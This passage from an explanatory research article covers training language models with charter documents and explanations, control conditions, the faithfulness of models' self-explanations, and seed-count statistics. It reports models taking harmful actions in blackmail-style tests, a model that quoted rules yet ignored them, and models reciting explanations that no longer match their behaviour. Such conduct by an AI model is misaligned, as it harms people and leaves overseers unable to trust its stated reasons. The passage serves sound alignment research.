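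The documents also had a limited effect on rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. In another experiment, all the fine-tuning examples followed the charter, but they demonstrated only five of its seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two clauses 53% of the time if it had been trained on documents about them and 19% if it hadn't. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced worked examples of these two clauses with general descriptions.

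In a second setting, an invented version of Python, fine-tuning on some rules made models use others less often. GLM-4.5-Air had learned four rules only from documents. It used them in 75% of suitable problems before fine-tuning on different rules, and in 50% afterwards.

The documents' effect also depended on the fine-tuning method. In a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters, they raised charter choices by 34 percentage points when the model then learned by imitating ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points when it learned from rewards without writing out its reasoning. A version that did write out its reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

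They also tested whether documents change how a model learns from examples, or merely add an effect of their own. For a trait score $T$, with $D$ for documents and $F$ for fine-tuning, the interaction is

$$T_{D+F}-T_{F}-T_{D}+T_{\text{neither}}.$$

Suppose the score is 20 with neither documents nor fine-tuning, 40 with documents alone, 30 with fine-tuning alone and 50 with both. The separate gains of 20 and 10 points add up to the combined gain of 30, so the interaction is zero. If the score with both were 70, the interaction would be 20.

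The researchers applied this to six models in a reproduction of an earlier experiment. The documents linked a liking for cream cheese either to affordability or to America, and fine-tuning taught only the liking. Of the twelve interactions, six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were not significantly different from zero. The documents sometimes made a model more pro-American without any fine-tuning on cream cheese, so a higher score after both stages doesn't prove that the documents changed what the model learned from the examples.

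Documents did help in a reproduction that used blackmail-style tests. Training Qwen2.5-32B on examples of good conduct with reasoning left the rate of harmful actions at 44%, and adding documents about the intended principles lowered it to 6%. When 2% of the examples showed the opposite conduct, the rate was 31% with the documents and 65% without them. When 20% did, the rate was 67% even with the documents, about the same as before any of this training.

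Most of these experiments used one seed per condition, and the dispatcher's task is much simpler than an assistant's work. Baines and colleagues also expect that the leading AI companies have more effective methods than the public ones copied in these experiments.

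## Checking that the explanation changed the feature used

Suppose the developer fine-tunes a model to write explanations after its labels, such as "X, because it defines a function". The model then labels every ordinary test passage correctly and gives sensible reasons. At least three things could have happened:

- The model sorts by content, and its explanations are accurate.
- It sorts by language, and has separately learned to write sentences about code.
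- The extra text improved its training in general, and text about anything else would have worked as well.

### Control conditions

She can tell these apart by training copies on several versions of the data, with the same passages and labels but different text after the label. The percentages below are invented. They give the share of conflict cases on which the copies would follow content in each situation:

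| Text after the label | Example | Model uses the explained feature | Model only recites | Any text helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "X" | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Explanation of content | "X, because it defines a function" | 90% | 10% | 40% |
| Explanation of language | "X, because the comments are in Spanish" | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| True but irrelevant, same length | "X, and copper conducts electricity well" | 10% | 10% | 40% |
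| Scrambled words | "X, garden a because function describes" | 10% | 10% | 40% |

As in the prompting experiments, explanations that name the rival feature are the most useful control. Copies that already follow language on 90% of conflict cases can't follow it much more often, so she should compare log-odds as well as percentages.

The irrelevant facts have to be independent of the label. If a fact about copper always followed X and a fact about Paris always followed Y, the facts would carry the same information as the labels.

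She should draw the words for the scrambled text at random from the explanations for both labels. If she only shuffles the words within each explanation, "function" still appears after code and never after prose, so a model still has to represent content to predict it. A second scrambled version that shuffles each explanation's own words would show how much the model learns from the words without their order.

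In practice, the effect will probably come partly from having extra text and partly from what the text means. Suppose the copies follow content on 10% of conflict cases with no text, 25% with irrelevant text and 70% with content explanations. If the effects simply add up, 15 of the 60 points come from having extra text and 45 from its meaning. She also needs the condition without text because irrelevant text can do harm, as swapped explanations did in one of the prompting experiments.

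She can't tell from the share of conflict cases whether a model recites explanations without using them or never learned them, so she also has to read what the copies write. A copy that labels a Spanish poem "X, because it defines a function" has learned the explanation's wording but is still sorting by language. Probes are a poor substitute for reading the outputs, because naming a feature hardly changed the activations that probes measure.

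### Early tests with perfectly correlated features

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, tested whether giving a model explanations as input could help it choose between two perfectly correlated features. The negative results they discuss for explanations as training targets came from earlier studies.

Each input was a list of 20 whole numbers. The label depended on whether one particular number appeared more often than another, for example whether there were more 80s than 40s. The list also contained a second pair, such as 17 and 27, that had no effect on the label. The two comparisons always agreed in training, but only half the time in testing.

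Even when the researchers told the model which pair mattered, it scored only about 75%. A model would get this score by following the "either" rule from the developer's grid, which answers 1 whenever either comparison favours 1. That rule is right whenever the comparisons agree and in half of the cases where they conflict.

Naming the pair also failed when the two comparisons were uncorrelated in training, although a fuller explanation that listed both pairs gave over 99% accuracy in that setting. Hase and Bansal point out that the explanation was only some extra numbers at the end of a list of numbers, and nothing in the input marked them as advice. They expected language models to learn how to interpret explanations during pretraining.

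Two years later, Ludan, Meng and colleagues tried explanations in ordinary English on GPT-3 (*Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, 2023). They selected 1,000 training examples for each task so that a shortcut matched the label perfectly. In one case, every offensive post was long and every inoffensive post was short. Other shortcuts included the tense of the first verb and whether the first noun was plural. People had written the explanations for the original datasets, so they dealt with the task, not the shortcut.

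The researchers then tested the models on 500 examples without this correlation. The table compares models trained on ordinary data with models trained on data containing a shortcut, averaged over four shortcuts:

| Task | Labels only, ordinary → shortcut | With explanations, ordinary → shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the more plausible sentence | 97.0% → 91.9% | 95.6% → 91.7% |
| Checking facts | 84.2% → 69.1% | 85.0% → 79.1% |
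| Inference | 91.6% → 71.4% | 89.2% → 84.4% |
| Detecting offensive posts | 79.0% → 67.9% | 75.0% → 70.4% |

Explanations prevented most of the damage in the fact-checking and inference tasks, but made little difference in the plausibility task. On ordinary data, they slightly lowered accuracy in three of the four tasks.

Ludan and colleagues also measured the correlation between the model's answers and the shortcut. In fact checking, it fell from 0.54 without explanations to 0.23 with them. If half the test examples were conflict cases and both answers were equally common, the share of conflict cases on which the model followed the shortcut would be

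$$p = 1 - \text{accuracy} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{correlation}.$$

This gives about 58% without explanations and 33% with them. Some of the 33% must be ordinary mistakes, since a model trained without the shortcut was wrong on about 15% of examples.

Of the tests in language models, this is the closest to the odd-one-out experiment, because the shortcut and the intended feature were perfectly correlated in training. But GPT-3 wrote its explanation before its answer, so the explanation could also have helped at test time. The main comparison was between explanations and no explanations, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the explanations' meaning.

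### Random words in place of explanations

*Regularization Through Reasoning*, the November 2025 study of fine-tuning classifiers with explanations, includes a relevant control. Researchers at Amazon fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, to rate conversations for naturalness, comprehensiveness and staying on topic. They used six datasets, each with 10,000 conversations for training and 5,000 for testing. Three other language models each generated ratings and explanations using four prompts. The researchers averaged the 12 ratings and had a language model merge the 12 explanations into one.

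Training with explanations gave a lower test loss than training on ratings alone in all 18 combinations of dataset and rating. It usually also helped on datasets the model wasn't trained on. For example, when a model trained on film dialogue rated the naturalness of conversations about Amazon products, explanations cut its average squared error from 0.0385 to 0.0162.

The researchers then replaced the explanations with random words. These are the results for naturalness after one pass through a mixture of the six datasets, averaged over seven test sets:

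| Text added to the rating | Squared error × 1,000 | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 0% |
| Random dictionary words | 16.8 | 21% |
| Random words from all the explanations | 15.4 | 45% |
| Random words from explanations of the same rating | 15.0 | 53% |
| The real explanations | 12.4 | 100% |

Words drawn from all the explanations contain no information about the conversation being rated, but they still gave nearly half the gain. The researchers suggest that the random words act as regularisation, which makes the model less likely to overfit the ratings. Matching the words to the rating added only a little. Random dictionary words helped least, and on several test sets the model did no better with them than with no text.

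A comparison with no explanations would have credited the meaning of the explanations with roughly twice the effect measured here. Even the measured effect is the most that meaning could account for, because the real explanations, unlike the random words, were also fluent text about the right conversation. Fluent explanations of a different conversation would have tested whether the model needed the meaning or just coherent language. The researchers report no repeated runs with different seeds, so the small differences between kinds of random words could be due to chance.

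The study also measured only errors in ratings and included no conflict cases. Its result is a good reason to include scrambled text as a control, but it doesn't show whether explanations change a model's feature preference.

### Comparing stated reasons with behaviour

One way to check a stated reason is to remove the feature it mentions and see whether the answer changes. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, used this idea in June 2026 to test whether a model's explanations keep up when its behaviour changes:

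1. They added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and recorded the answers of Qwen3-8B with and without it.
2. From these answers they wrote true explanations, such as "The response would change to B" if the hint were removed.
3. They fine-tuned the model to give these explanations, with a penalty for changing its answers to the original questions.
4. They recorded the new model's answers and compared its explanations with both its old and its new behaviour.

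Some answers changed despite the penalty, so some of the training explanations were no longer true of the model. Where the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% in a similar test of moral judgements about Reddit users, and 63% in a test of whether the user's stated role affected refusals. The researchers never trained the model on explanations of its new behaviour.

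In the hint test, the explanations matched the model's new behaviour about 88% of the time and its original behaviour 78.5% of the time. To check whether the new behaviour was just easier to describe, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the new model's answers and explanations. The copy matched the new model's behaviour only 78.5% of the time, so the new model had some advantage in explaining itself.

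Without the penalty, the model's answers changed much more. Its explanations instead matched its original behaviour better than its current behaviour, so it had learned to recite explanations that were no longer accurate.

Guo and colleagues also looked for a link between answers and explanations inside the model. They copied activations from one prompt into another, one layer and position at a time, and measured how much this changed the answer and the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, 0.53 in the one trained without it and 0.20 in the original. For the answers without a hint, however, they found a clear link only when copying in one of the two directions.

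The explanations also changed with further training. The researchers taught the model answers to nonsense questions, such as which "microphase label" belongs to a "sorvian crystal", without giving it explanations for them. Its explanations were right 90.5% of the time for these questions and 79.8% of the time for new nonsense questions. They also reflected changes in behaviour caused by four kinds of more realistic training data, including warm, empathetic chats.

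These results have limits. When the researchers deliberately made 40% or more of the training explanations wrong about the model's current behaviour, the model's explanations stopped being accurate. Using low-rank LoRA instead of full fine-tuning also removed the advantage for current behaviour. The researchers can't explain why a high learning rate increased that advantage even though it changed the model's behaviour a great deal. Each model learned only one narrow task, with a fixed form of explanation.

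Guo and colleagues trained the model to describe what it did, whereas the developer's explanations describe what her model should do. If her model sorts by language, "because it defines a function" is a false account of its reason when training starts, and she can't assume that training will make it true.

She can still use the same test. For each passage, she asks the model whether its label would change if the passage were in the other language, then translates the passage and checks whether the label changes. She should score the cases where the label changes separately from those where it doesn't. If translation changes the label in only 5% of cases, a model that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time, even if it can't predict its own labels.

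A model that sorts by language, and whose explanations cite language, would pass this test perfectly. The test only detects inaccurate explanations, so she still needs the conflict cases to find out whether training on explanations made the model sort by content.

### How many copies to train

Suppose the developer trains three copies with content explanations, using different seeds, and tests each on 1,200 conflict cases. They follow content on 85%, 83% and 52% of the cases (invented numbers). The mean of 73% looks like a clear success.

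For a share $p$ measured on 1,200 cases, the 95% margin is $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/1200}$, or about 2 points for the best copy and 3 for the worst. Answers from the same copy aren't independent evidence about the training method, because they all depend on what that copy happened to learn. Pooling all 3,600 answers and reporting 73% with a margin of 1.4 points would therefore understate the uncertainty about the method.

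To judge the method, she has to treat each copy as one observation. The standard deviation of the three scores is $s=18.5$ points. With $n=3$, the multiplier for a 95% interval is $t=4.30$, which gives

$$73.3 \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \;=\; 73.3 \pm 4.30\times\frac{18.5}{\sqrt{3}} \;\approx\; 73 \pm 46.$$

The interval runs from 27% to 119%. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the formula's bell-curve assumption fits them badly, but no reasonable method could give a precise estimate from three copies that differ this much. Testing each copy on ten times as many conflict cases would hardly change the interval. Hase and Bansal had 50,000 test sequences, enough for a margin of error of 0.26 percentage points at 90% accuracy, so they based their intervals on 5 to 10 seeds.

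She can claim that training with explanations produced two copies that mostly follow content and one that doesn't consistently follow either feature. She can't claim that the method makes models follow content more than half the time on average, or that it works better than irrelevant text. If the standard deviation stays at 18.5 points, more copies would narrow the interval as follows:

| Copies in total | 95% margin for the mean |
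|---|---|
| 3 | ±46 points |
| 5 | ±23 points |
| 10 | ±13 points |
| 16 | ±10 points |
| 55 | ±5 points |

Seven more copies would be a sensible next step, or thirteen more if she needs a margin of 10 points. Three scores give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so she should recalculate it once she has ten. She should also decide the number in advance, since stopping as soon as the mean looks good would bias the result.

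If copies tend either to learn content or to fail, the success rate is more useful than the mean. Two successes in three copies are compatible with a true rate from 9% to 99%, and seven in ten with a rate from 35% to 93%.

The control conditions need as many copies as the content explanations, so ten seeds and five kinds of text require 50 training runs. She can remove some of the chance variation by using the same ten seeds in every condition and comparing copies that share a seed, provided a seed has a similar effect whatever the text.
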